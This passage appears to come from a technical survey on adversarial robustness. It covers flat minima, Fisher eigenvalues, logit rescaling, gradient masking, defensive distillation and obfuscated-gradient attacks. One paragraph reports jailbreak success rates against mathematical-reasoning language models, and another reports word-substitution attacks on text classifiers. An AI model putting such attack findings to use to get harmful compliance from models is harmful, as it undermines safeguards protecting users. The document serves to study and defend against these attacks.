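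In several of Wu and colleagues' experiments, flatter loss came with a smaller gap between training and test robustness, but not with higher test robustness. Stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap of the methods they compared, but not the highest test robustness, because robustness on the training images was still only about 60%. Increasing $\gamma$ to 0.02 also made the loss flatter while lowering test robustness. When they replaced the worst-case weight change with a random one, a large enough change flattened the loss about as much as AWP did, but made the network so hard to train that test robustness fell.

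#### Correlations across training methods

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically instead of judging it from plots. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss under random changes to each layer's weights of up to half the weights' norm. Their worst-case measure uses the most damaging change of up to 0.075% of that norm. For both measures, they recomputed the adversarial examples for the altered weights.

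Across many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the average-case flatness measure correlated at 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The worst-case measure correlated at 0.54, although AWP works by limiting worst-case changes. Both correlations are with loss, and Stutz and colleagues point out that a lower adversarial loss often does not mean fewer errors. When the average loss is above $\log 10$, lowering it mostly makes wrong predictions less confident. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved the average-case measure but improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

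Six of their training methods illustrate the difference between robustness and the training-test gap. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the rise in loss refers to the final epoch:

| Training | Average-case rise in loss | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Test images, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
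| With SiLU activation | 1.71 | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| With Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| With self-supervision | 0.33 | 55.0% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| With AWP | 0.35 | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, produced the flattest network in the comparison. It was more robust than standard adversarial training at the final epoch, but 2.3 points less robust with early stopping. The network trained with extra unlabelled images was about as flat as the one trained with self-supervision, but about eight points more robust. Across all 19 methods, flatness of the adversarial loss correlates more strongly with the training-test gap than with robustness. The average-case rise in adversarial loss has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the gap and 0.72 with test error under attack.

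Stutz and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that flatness improves robustness. But the early-stopping results suggest that methods that find flat minima mainly prevent the loss of robustness late in training, which early stopping also prevents. AWP and unlabelled data are exceptions, since both still beat standard adversarial training after early stopping. Unlabelled data also gives the network more examples to learn from, so its advantage may not come from flatness.

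### Weight space compared with input space

Other researchers looked for a relation between adversarial robustness and the shape of the ordinary loss. Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, associated large eigenvalues of the weight Hessian with poor robustness, but acknowledged that these eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights. Stutz and colleagues showed how strong this dependence is by rescaling an adversarially trained network. Its largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, with no change in robustness. Across their networks, they found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness. They also found that adversarial training with a smaller batch size improved robustness without making the adversarial loss look flatter.

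Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss in weight space and in input space for two CIFAR-10 ResNets, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Both had about 90% clean accuracy, but under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, the standard network's accuracy was 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's was 44.71%. The two networks had similarly wide, flat minima in weight space. In input space, the standard network's loss had a narrow valley with steep sides, while the adversarially trained network's loss stayed low over a wide area.

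This is a clear counterexample to the idea that flatness of the ordinary loss is enough for robustness. It doesn't show that flatness and robustness are uncorrelated, because it involves only two networks and Yu and colleagues compared the weight-space plots by eye. Stutz and colleagues warn that such plots can mislead, since AWP networks look flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones.

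Yu and colleagues also compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one in input space, using 100 MNIST images. They measured how the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit changed with the input. The absolute slopes of this gap summed to about 500 for the ordinary network and 50 for the adversarially trained one. The corresponding figures for the Hessian were 1.26 and 0.53, so slope distinguished the networks much more clearly than curvature did. They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on this slope. Under a ten-step attack with a limit of 3/255, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 54.6%, compared with 64.2% for adversarial training. At 9/255, it was 20.3%, compared with 41.1%. They say accuracy declined because penalizing the slope at an image controls the network only within a limited range around that image.

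### Data augmentation and flatness

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, is another way to change flatness. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue that augmentation flattens the ordinary loss in weight space if some of the altered copies lie very close to the originals. For each small change to an image, they look for a weight change that produces the same output, and they bound its size using the network's derivatives with respect to the image and the weights. The matching weight change can differ from image to image, as in the linear identity behind the proposed guarantee. Their flatness theorem also compares only the sharpest perfect solutions with and without augmentation, so it does not show that a typical trained network becomes flatter.

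They tested five augmentations on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet. Lower values mean a flatter loss on both sharpness measures below, and the last two columns give accuracy under PGD:

| Augmentation | Low-pass filter measure | PAC-Bayes measure | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 166.72 | 22.33% | 1.52% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 116.70 | 29.32% | 0.43% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 113.68 | 23.70% | 0.14% |
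| PixMix | 0.37 | 105.30 | 34.76% | 0.54% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 66.89 | 8.93% | 0.00% |
| StyleAugment | 1.14 | 122.76 | 8.87% | 0.03% |

The rank correlation between flatness and accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack is 0.89 for the first measure but only 0.26 for the PAC-Bayes measure. The network trained with DeepAugment is the flattest by the PAC-Bayes measure, yet it is much less robust than the network trained without augmentation. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, every network failed almost completely, and all five augmentations slightly reduced the accuracy that remained.

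Yoo and Yoon conclude that augmentations improve overall robustness when the augmented images stay close to the originals, but their average includes fog, blur and other ordinary corruptions, on which the gains were much larger than under adversarial attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, they report flatter minima for every augmentation except StyleAugment, but AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix reduced accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack by 1.0 to 5.7 points.

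### Sharper networks from less training data

Differences in clean accuracy can confound comparisons of sharpness and robustness. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adjusting the number of training images until both networks in a pair had nearly the same accuracy. For one set of pairs, they used a data-valuation method to rank training images by how much each one helps the network, then compared a network trained on a few of the most valuable images with one trained on a larger number of the least valuable. For the other set, they compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch on more images from the target task.

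They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the ordinary test loss that they could find within a small distance of the weights. For robustness, they ran PGD for 40 steps at 8/255 and counted how many of the 40 successive images the network still classified correctly. The arrows run from the network with more task-specific images to the one with fewer:

| Pair | Training images | Sharpness | Correct PGD steps |
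|---|---|---|---|
| *Least and most valuable images* | | | |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5,000 → 1,180 | 0.0410 → 0.0591 | 3.85 → 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin transformer | 5,000 → 700 | 0.0170 → 0.0189 | 0.70 → 0.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50,000 → 12,000 | 0.0548 → 0.0600 | 20.89 → 10.46 |
| PubFig83 faces, ResNet-18 | 4,000 → 1,950 | 0.1234 → 0.1475 | 2.34 → 1.30 |
| *From scratch and pre-trained* | | | |
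| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4,000 → 1,850 | 0.0311 → 0.1332 | 3.58 → 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin transformer | 28,000 → 180 | 0.0010 → 0.0373 | 3.22 → 0.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20,000 → 4,700 | 0.0511 → 0.1201 | 14.03 → 3.64 |
| PubFig83 faces, ResNet-18 | 3,680 → 2,800 | 0.1349 → 0.2551 | 1.83 → 0.41 |

In all eight pairs, the network with fewer task-specific images was sharper and withstood fewer attack steps. The differences in sharpness are less convincing for the first four pairs. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, sharpness had a standard deviation of about 0.014 across three training runs, not much less than the difference of 0.018 between the two networks.

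Outside the pairs, too, flatter networks were sometimes less robust. The Swin transformer with 5,000 images was flatter than either ResNet in the first row but withstood fewer steps than both. On PubFig83, training on the 3,000 most valuable images gave a flatter network than training on the full dataset (0.1296 against 0.1550), but it withstood only 1.27 steps, compared with 3.32.

Part of the difficulty is how sharpness and robustness were measured. The weight change was limited to the same absolute length for every group of weights, so the sharpness values depend on the scale of the weights. The step count is also an unusual measure of robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network with standard training on the full dataset stayed correct for 36.93 of the 40 steps, but such networks normally lose almost all their accuracy at this limit on the image change. PGD may therefore have failed on many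 of those images.

Even with perfect measurements, the pairs could not establish that sharpness causes vulnerability, because Liu and colleagues changed the training data, which could have affected sharpness and robustness separately. Fewer or less varied images might both leave the decision boundary poorly determined around test images and lead to a sharper minimum. The networks trained on fewer images were also more overconfident in seven of the eight pairs, which is another possible common factor. A causal test would keep the images fixed and change only sharpness. SAM comes closer, but it can also change how steeply the network responds to its input, and its measured benefits are limited to small attacks.

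### Evidence from language models

Attacks on language models usually change words, so there is no direct equivalent of a limit such as 8/255. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and tested it with two attacks that search for misleading word substitutions. SAM left accuracy almost unchanged at 84.6%. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1%, while the stronger attack still succeeded 74.5% of the time, down from 84.1%. Adding examples from either attack to the training data worked slightly better against that attack, with success rates of 16.9% and 71.7% respectively, but much less well against the other. SAM's benefit was therefore broader.

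Liu and colleagues compared three existing models for mathematical reasoning, each with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained conventionally, including on example answers. SimpleRL and PRIME skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On school mathematics problems, sharpness was 0.06 for the Instruct model, 0.91 for SimpleRL and 0.56 for PRIME. In a robustness test, all three solved more than 98% of the original problems, but on versions with misleading changes to the wording, accuracy fell to 89.3% for the Instruct model and about 82% for the other two.

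The sharper models were also easier to jailbreak: an attacker could more often find a prompt that made them comply with a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 91.92% of requests for the Instruct model, 100% for SimpleRL and 99.04% for PRIME. But the average successful attack on PRIME took only 0.41 search steps, so at least 59% of the successes needed no search. The sharper models may have had less training in refusing harmful requests, which would make them easy to jailbreak regardless of their sharpness.

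Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, tests sensitivity to weight changes more directly. It reduced the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 0.1 points for the Instruct model, 2.1 for SimpleRL and 5.9 for PRIME. The two sharper models lost more, as expected, but PRIME lost more than SimpleRL despite its lower measured sharpness.

Liu and colleagues found the same differences in robustness and jailbreaking between the Instruct and SimpleRL versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, but did not report the sharpness of either version. Because they compared finished models whose training differed in several ways, they associate the results with the training pipeline and do not attribute them to any single omitted stage.

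## Confidence and hidden gradients: when the measures change and robustness does not

Rescaling a network's logits does not move its decision boundaries, so it should not change a measure of robustness. Yet it changes the eigenvalues of the input Fisher matrix, the curvature of the loss and relative sharpness, sometimes by many orders of magnitude.

### Rescaling a two-class model

The earlier two-class linear model has a weight vector of length 2, a logit of 2 and a boundary at a distance of 1. Multiplying its weights and bias by a constant gives these values:

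| Factor | Probability of the correct class | Gradient norm of the loss | Top Fisher eigenvalue | Distance under the quadratic model | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 17.4 | 1 |

With a factor of 5, the top eigenvalue falls from 0.42 to 0.0045, but an attacker still needs exactly the same change to the input. The quadratic model of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the input, then puts the boundary more than 17 times too far away. They warn in a remark on their bounds that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

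Halving the weights also lowers the eigenvalue, to 0.20, so the eigenvalue does not even move in a consistent direction as the scale changes. If $m$ is the logit and $d$ the distance to the boundary, the eigenvalue in this model is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Rescaling changes $m$ but not $d$. As $m$ grows, the numerator rises to a maximum of about 0.44 at $m = 2.4$ and then falls almost exponentially, so the distance cannot exceed $0.66/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$. If the eigenvalue is 4, the boundary must lie within 0.33 of the input. If it is 0.0045, the boundary could be at any distance up to about 10. In this model, an input with a large eigenvalue must therefore be fragile, but a small eigenvalue may be due only to high confidence.

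### The factor that the measures share

The input Fisher matrix, the input Hessian of a ReLU network and relative sharpness all collapse because they depend on $p(1-p)$, or on the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ when there are more than two classes. In the two-class model without a bias, and with the average row subtracted from the weights, relative sharpness equals the top Fisher eigenvalue times the squared length of the input, so rescaling reduces both by the same proportion.

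Walter and colleagues derive how the same matrix determines the curvature in every layer of a ReLU network. Let $H_l$ hold the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs of layer $l$, let $W_l$ be the layer's weights, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

$$H_{l-1} = W_l^\top D_l\,H_l\,D_l W_l.$$

The recursion starts with $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ at the logits. If the network is almost certain of its prediction, this matrix is almost zero, and so is the curvature in every earlier layer unless the weights are large enough to compensate.

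Scaling up the logits eventually shrinks the starting matrix faster than it enlarges the last-layer weights. Suppose the highest logit exceeds every other by at least $\Delta$, and multiply all $K$ logits by $\alpha$. The trace of the starting matrix is then at most $2(K-1)e^{-\alpha\Delta}$. With ten classes and a gap of 2, this bound is 0.0008 for a factor of 5 and $4\times10^{-8}$ for a factor of 10, while the squared norm of the last-layer weights grows only 25-fold and 100-fold. Walter and colleagues conclude that any sharpness measure tends to zero under such scaling if it is bounded by powers of the weight norm and the Hessian norm. This is too broad as stated, because the weight norm alone meets their condition but grows without limit. The argument holds for measures that contain the Hessian as a factor, including its trace, its largest eigenvalue and relative sharpness.

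Walter and colleagues prove that the Hessian with respect to the last-layer weights also vanishes for confident, correct predictions under squared error on the probabilities and under the focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples. Their proof excludes label smoothing, but the Hessian vanishes there too, because the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are still $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ for any target probabilities that add up to 1. Label smoothing can only keep the Hessian from vanishing indirectly, by penalizing very confident predictions during training.

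### Flattening trained networks without retraining

Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss along a very weak attack of 25 steps, each of length 0.001. The total $\ell_2$ length was at most 0.025, a twentieth of the usual limit, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly. Because few predictions changed, the experiment mainly measured how much the loss rose.

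Larger factors made the rise much smaller, and for most images it approached zero. Walter and colleagues plot the loss for one image in detail. It rose from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose suddenly. They call the flat part a basin and its end the take-off point. The same pattern appeared in three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

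The two-class model behaves in the same way. The loss rises by 0.1 after a move of 0.32 towards the boundary with a factor of 1, 0.77 with a factor of 5, and 0.98 with a factor of 50. At the boundary, which is at distance 1, the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the factor, so these distances can approach 1 but never reach it. Beyond the boundary, a larger factor makes the loss rise more steeply. As the factor grows, the flat basin therefore expands to fill the region where the prediction was already correct, and the sudden rise in loss occurs at the decision boundary.

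Under the loss-based definition of robustness from Walter and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.1, scaling by a factor of 50 triples the safe radius. Under the usual definition, the safe radius stays at 1 because scaling changes no predictions.

Walter and colleagues found that images with lower sharpness had wider basins, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. If a basin ends at the boundary, this result is much like the relation Zhao and colleagues found between Fisher eigenvalues and distance on 800 images, and the margin could explain both. Sharpness was less informative for comparing networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, yet its last-layer Hessian had a larger trace (1.0 versus 0.6). Walter and colleagues attribute this to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

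#### An apparent rise from 0% to 93%

In a stronger test, Walter and colleagues used ten PGD steps with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The original network had 0% robust accuracy. With its last-layer weights multiplied by 100, it kept 93% accuracy under this attack, equal to its accuracy on clean images. The attack had stopped working, but the scaled network still misclassified every adversarial example made for the original, so its true robust accuracy was 0%.

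They attribute the failure to a lack of curvature, which they say a gradient attack needs in order to succeed. This cannot be right as it stands, because a loss that rises in a straight line has no curvature and is the easiest kind to attack, since a single FGSM step is then optimal. A gradient attack needs a usable slope. Even a tiny slope should be enough for PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because each step depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. In the two-class model with exact arithmetic, the attack would take the same steps at every scale. The likely cause of the failure is rounding. The loss gradient for a confident prediction is proportional to a number close to $e^{-m}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero once $m$ exceeds about 104, and some software rounds it to zero at smaller values of $m$.

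### Sharpness along the path of an attack

An attack that does work carries the input from a region where the network is confidently right, through one where it is uncertain, and often into one where it is confidently wrong. The two-class model, at its original scale, gives the following values along the shortest path:

| Distance moved | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Gradient norm of the loss | Top Fisher eigenvalue |
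|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 1 (boundary) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

As in the earlier discussion of detectors, the eigenvalue peaks at the boundary and falls off equally on both sides.

Walter and colleagues observed this rise and fall in a trained network. They attacked a ResNet-18 with ten PGD steps of 2/255, again with a limit of 8/255, and computed relative sharpness after each step. Sharpness peaked within the first few steps and then dropped almost to zero, while the loss continued to climb before levelling off. The same peak appeared in earlier layers of a WideResNet and, though less regularly, for individual prompts in an attack on three language models. Walter and colleagues call the region beyond the peak the "Uncanny Valley" because it is as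 flat as the surroundings of a correctly classified image.

The name fits the curvature but not the slope. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish there, yet in the table the gradient norm of the loss rises to 2, the full length of the weight vector. For a confident error, the derivative of the cross-entropy is close to −1 for the correct class's logit and close to 1 for the predicted one, so the loss keeps rising almost linearly for as long as the attack can keep moving. The levelling off in their experiment may be due to the limit on perturbation size, which four steps of 2/255 are enough to reach. Only the loss computed for the wrong, predicted class has both a slope and a curvature near zero.

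#### Why adversarial examples look both curved and flat

Zhao and colleagues report that Fisher eigenvalues rise along the direction of an attack and are larger at adversarial examples than at clean images, whereas Walter and colleagues report that adversarial examples lie in exceptionally flat regions. Both can be right, because attacks stop at different distances past the decision boundary. Attacks that minimize the change needed to succeed, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, end just across the boundary, where uncertainty and curvature are near their peak. PGD with a fixed limit continues after the prediction changes, and on an ordinary network the remaining distance is usually enough to reach a confident error.

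The evidence for this account is good but indirect, because Zhao and colleagues measured Fisher eigenvalues while Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness, mostly on different networks. But both measures include the confidence factor, and the PGD experiment shows both the rise and the fall within a single attack. A direct test would extend the paths of Zhao and colleagues well past the boundary and check whether the eigenvalues fall again.

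In a preliminary result on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, Walter and colleagues separated clean from adversarial images with 92% accuracy using a single threshold on relative sharpness. By this account, a threshold that flags unusually flat inputs would miss an attack that stops at the decision boundary, and a detector that flags high Fisher eigenvalues can miss one that goes far beyond it.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

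Researchers met the problem of hidden gradients long before the recent work on flatness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that aimed to shrink the gradients an attacker uses. It relies on a temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

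A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation first trains a network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities to relabel the training images. A second network with the same architecture then learns from these softer labels at the same temperature. The temperature returns to 1 when the second network is used.

The success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to a smoother network, whose gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. They supported this explanation by showing mathematically that a higher temperature reduces the derivatives of the output if the logits stay fixed.

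But the logits do not stay fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that when a network is trained at temperature $T$, its logits grow about $T$ times larger, which offsets the temperature. The average sum of absolute logits was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. Returning the temperature to 1 then leaves the network extremely confident. The same effect appears in the two-class rescaling example, where multiplying the weights by about 37 shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$ but leaves the boundary at a distance of 1.

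Carlini and Wagner restored the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the gradients and by changing how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class for 96.4% of the images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images for an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was no safer.

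Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirmed that gradients in distilled networks often round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Its new attacks, which work directly on the logits, succeeded on every image. The study concludes that distillation adds almost no protection. This fits the MNIST results, where distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ change made by the attack from 1.76 to 2.2, but it fits CIFAR-10 less well, where the average nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM effective again, and the study could not explain why. Large logits therefore account for most of the apparent robustness, but perhaps not all of it.

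#### Obfuscated gradients

Defences can also hide gradients without relying on confidence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

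They use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences pass the image through a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network normally but, when computing gradients, replaces that step with a smooth approximation.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
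- Still others apply a network repeatedly, which makes the gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the repetitions.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks that use them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, allowing larger changes to the image does not increase success, and attacks with no size limit still fail on some images. Walter and colleagues' scaled ResNet-18 resembles the second case, since transferred examples succeeded where direct PGD failed.

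The signs are useful but not decisive. Athalye and colleagues noted that the signs may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise later researchers for treating them as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for metrics of its extent.

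#### The same failure in local measures

A robustness measure that relies on derivatives has the same weakness as an attack that follows them. Goodfellow (2018) illustrates this in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, using CLEVER, the score based on the largest gradient at sampled nearby points. Suppose each pixel value is rounded to one of 256 levels before the image enters a fragile network. This hardly affects ordinary 8-bit images, but the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER then gives the network a high robustness score, and the input Fisher matrix and the input Hessian would be zero as well.

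CLEVER formally applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. Random samples will almost always miss these ramps, but only if the ramps are very narrow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, about 600 of those values will lie on a ramp at any random point. For 100 samples to have an even chance of missing every ramp, each ramp can take up no more than about two millionths of a step.

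*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that when many points are sampled, some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. It accepts that layers without a derivative remain a concern. The reply is reasonable for defensive distillation, but it does not answer Goodfellow's more general objection that an estimate from samples is not a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

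### Removing the effect of scale

One remedy is to normalise the logits before running an attack or computing a measure. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, and report the accuracy that remained:

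| Network | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, made overconfident by rescaling | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Trained with a method that normalises gradients | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Recalibration here means choosing the temperature at which the predicted probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. The attacker searches with the recalibrated probabilities and then applies the altered text to the original network. The rescaled network predicted the same classes as the ordinary one, so the rise from 17.8% to 54.4% was entirely an artefact. The third network came from a published form of adversarial training whose normalisation step had accidentally caused extreme confidence.

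Making the network much less confident also produced a small apparent gain in robustness, from 17.8% to 21.0%. Recalibration did not remove this gain, but choosing the temperature at which an attack worked best did. As with the Fisher eigenvalue, both very high and very low confidence can give misleading results.

Training at a high temperature can actually make a network more robust. Raina and colleagues trained networks at a temperature of 200, and accuracy under the TextFooler attack, measured after recalibration, rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Training at a high temperature evidently changes more than the size of the logits, which might also be why defensive distillation increased the distances on CIFAR-10.

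Dividing the logits by a single temperature can undo only a uniform rescaling. If a network multiplied its logits by a different positive number at each input, its predicted classes would stay the same, but no single temperature would restore the original probabilities at every input.

A second remedy is to divide the margin by the norm of its gradient, $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. Any constant factor in the margin cancels, as it does in DeepFool, and in the two-class model the ratio gives the correct distance of 1 at every scale. But the ratio is still a local estimate. Replacing the logit in the two-class model with its cube root changes no prediction but triples the estimated distance. If a staircase function replaces the logit, the ratio is meaningless because the gradient is zero.

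Measuring over a finite radius, as with finite-step curvature, can reveal a steep rise that lies some way from the image. However, the result then depends on whether the radius extends past the boundary. In the two-class model, the finite-step curvature towards the boundary is as follows:

| Step length | Original network | Weights multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 6.6 |

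The rescaled network looks flatter than the original over the shorter step and much more sharply curved over the longer one, although both have the same decision boundary. Measurements over a finite radius therefore work best with a quantity that does not depend on scale, such as whether the predicted class changes.

Attacks that avoid gradients solve only part of the problem, since many of them follow changes in the predicted probabilities instead. Extreme confidence hides those too, and this is how it weakened the attacks in the experiments of Raina and colleagues. Attacks that use nothing except the predicted class are immune to it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe such methods, several of which search for the direction $v$ with the smallest value of

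$$g(v) = \min\{\,r>0 : \text{the predicted class at } x+rv \text{ is wrong}\,\}.$$

Since $g$ depends only on predicted classes, it does not change under a constant factor or one that varies with the input. The drawback is that the attacker needs repeated queries to find each value of $g$, and one established method typically samples 200 random directions for a single update. As with other attacks, the distances it finds are only upper bounds.

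## Explanations that do not need curvature

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too nonlinear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear, and that this also explains why the same examples fool networks with different architectures and training sets. By 2016, Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as generally accepted in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. It rests on an argument about sums, which a simple classifier illustrates.

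### A vulnerable classifier with a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes and 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its logit is $z = w^\top x + b$, it predicts the first class when $z$ is positive, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change each input by up to 8/255 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the others. The logit then falls by

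$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}$, or about 0.017. The attack therefore shifts the logit about 55 times as far as noise of the same size. An image with a logit of 0.5 has a 62% predicted probability of being in the first class, and its classification changes once the attack moves each input by slightly more than 4/255.

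Neither the logit nor the decision boundary has any curvature. The cross-entropy loss is curved because of the softmax, but the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian never exceeds 0.077, and the attack works just as well on the logit. Curvature is therefore not necessary for vulnerability. This does not rule out the claim that curvature increases vulnerability, because the bound that combines gradient and curvature compares losses with the same slope and margin.

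Linearity isn't sufficient for vulnerability either. If only one input had a nonzero weight, and that weight were 0.55, the gradient would have the same $\ell_2$ length as before, but changing that input by 8/255 would move the logit by only 0.017. The first classifier is fragile under an $\ell_\infty$ limit because thousands of small slopes add up.

This argument applies only if real networks are close enough to linear, which they may not be. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear regions along the path from an image to its FGSM example. The image and the example lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which is too strong, because a function with a hundred slight kinks can still be almost straight. The large gap between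 FGSM and PGD on ordinary networks is better evidence of nonlinearity, since it means that the gradient changes considerably as the input is perturbed.

Adversarial fine-tuning nearly closes that gap. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that adversarial training can make networks more linear. Robust networks thus tend to be more linear. This counts against the claim that networks are "too linear", but not against the argument about sums, because a linear network with small slopes is robust.

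#### The claim that Fisher information generalises the linear account

Zhao and colleagues present their Fisher account as a generalisation of the linear explanation. They prove that a small step along the top eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix has the same length under the Fisher metric before and after the network maps input to output, so the network does not "compress" the step. They assume nothing about the architecture in the proof, and they reproduce the effect in a network with smooth activations. They also say that linearity may not be a sufficient condition, which agrees with the single-input example.

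As a description, the Fisher account is more general, since it picks out the direction of $w$ in a two-class linear model and applies to any differentiable network. But the theorem holds for every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, so it doesn't explain what makes the top one dangerous. The eigenvalue also doesn't capture the sum over many inputs. In the classifier above, the eigenvalue is at most 0.077, and the image with a logit of 0.5 lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.90 from the boundary, beyond the usual limit of 0.5. Yet changes to the same image within the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit easily fool the classifier.

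### Gradient size and the number of inputs

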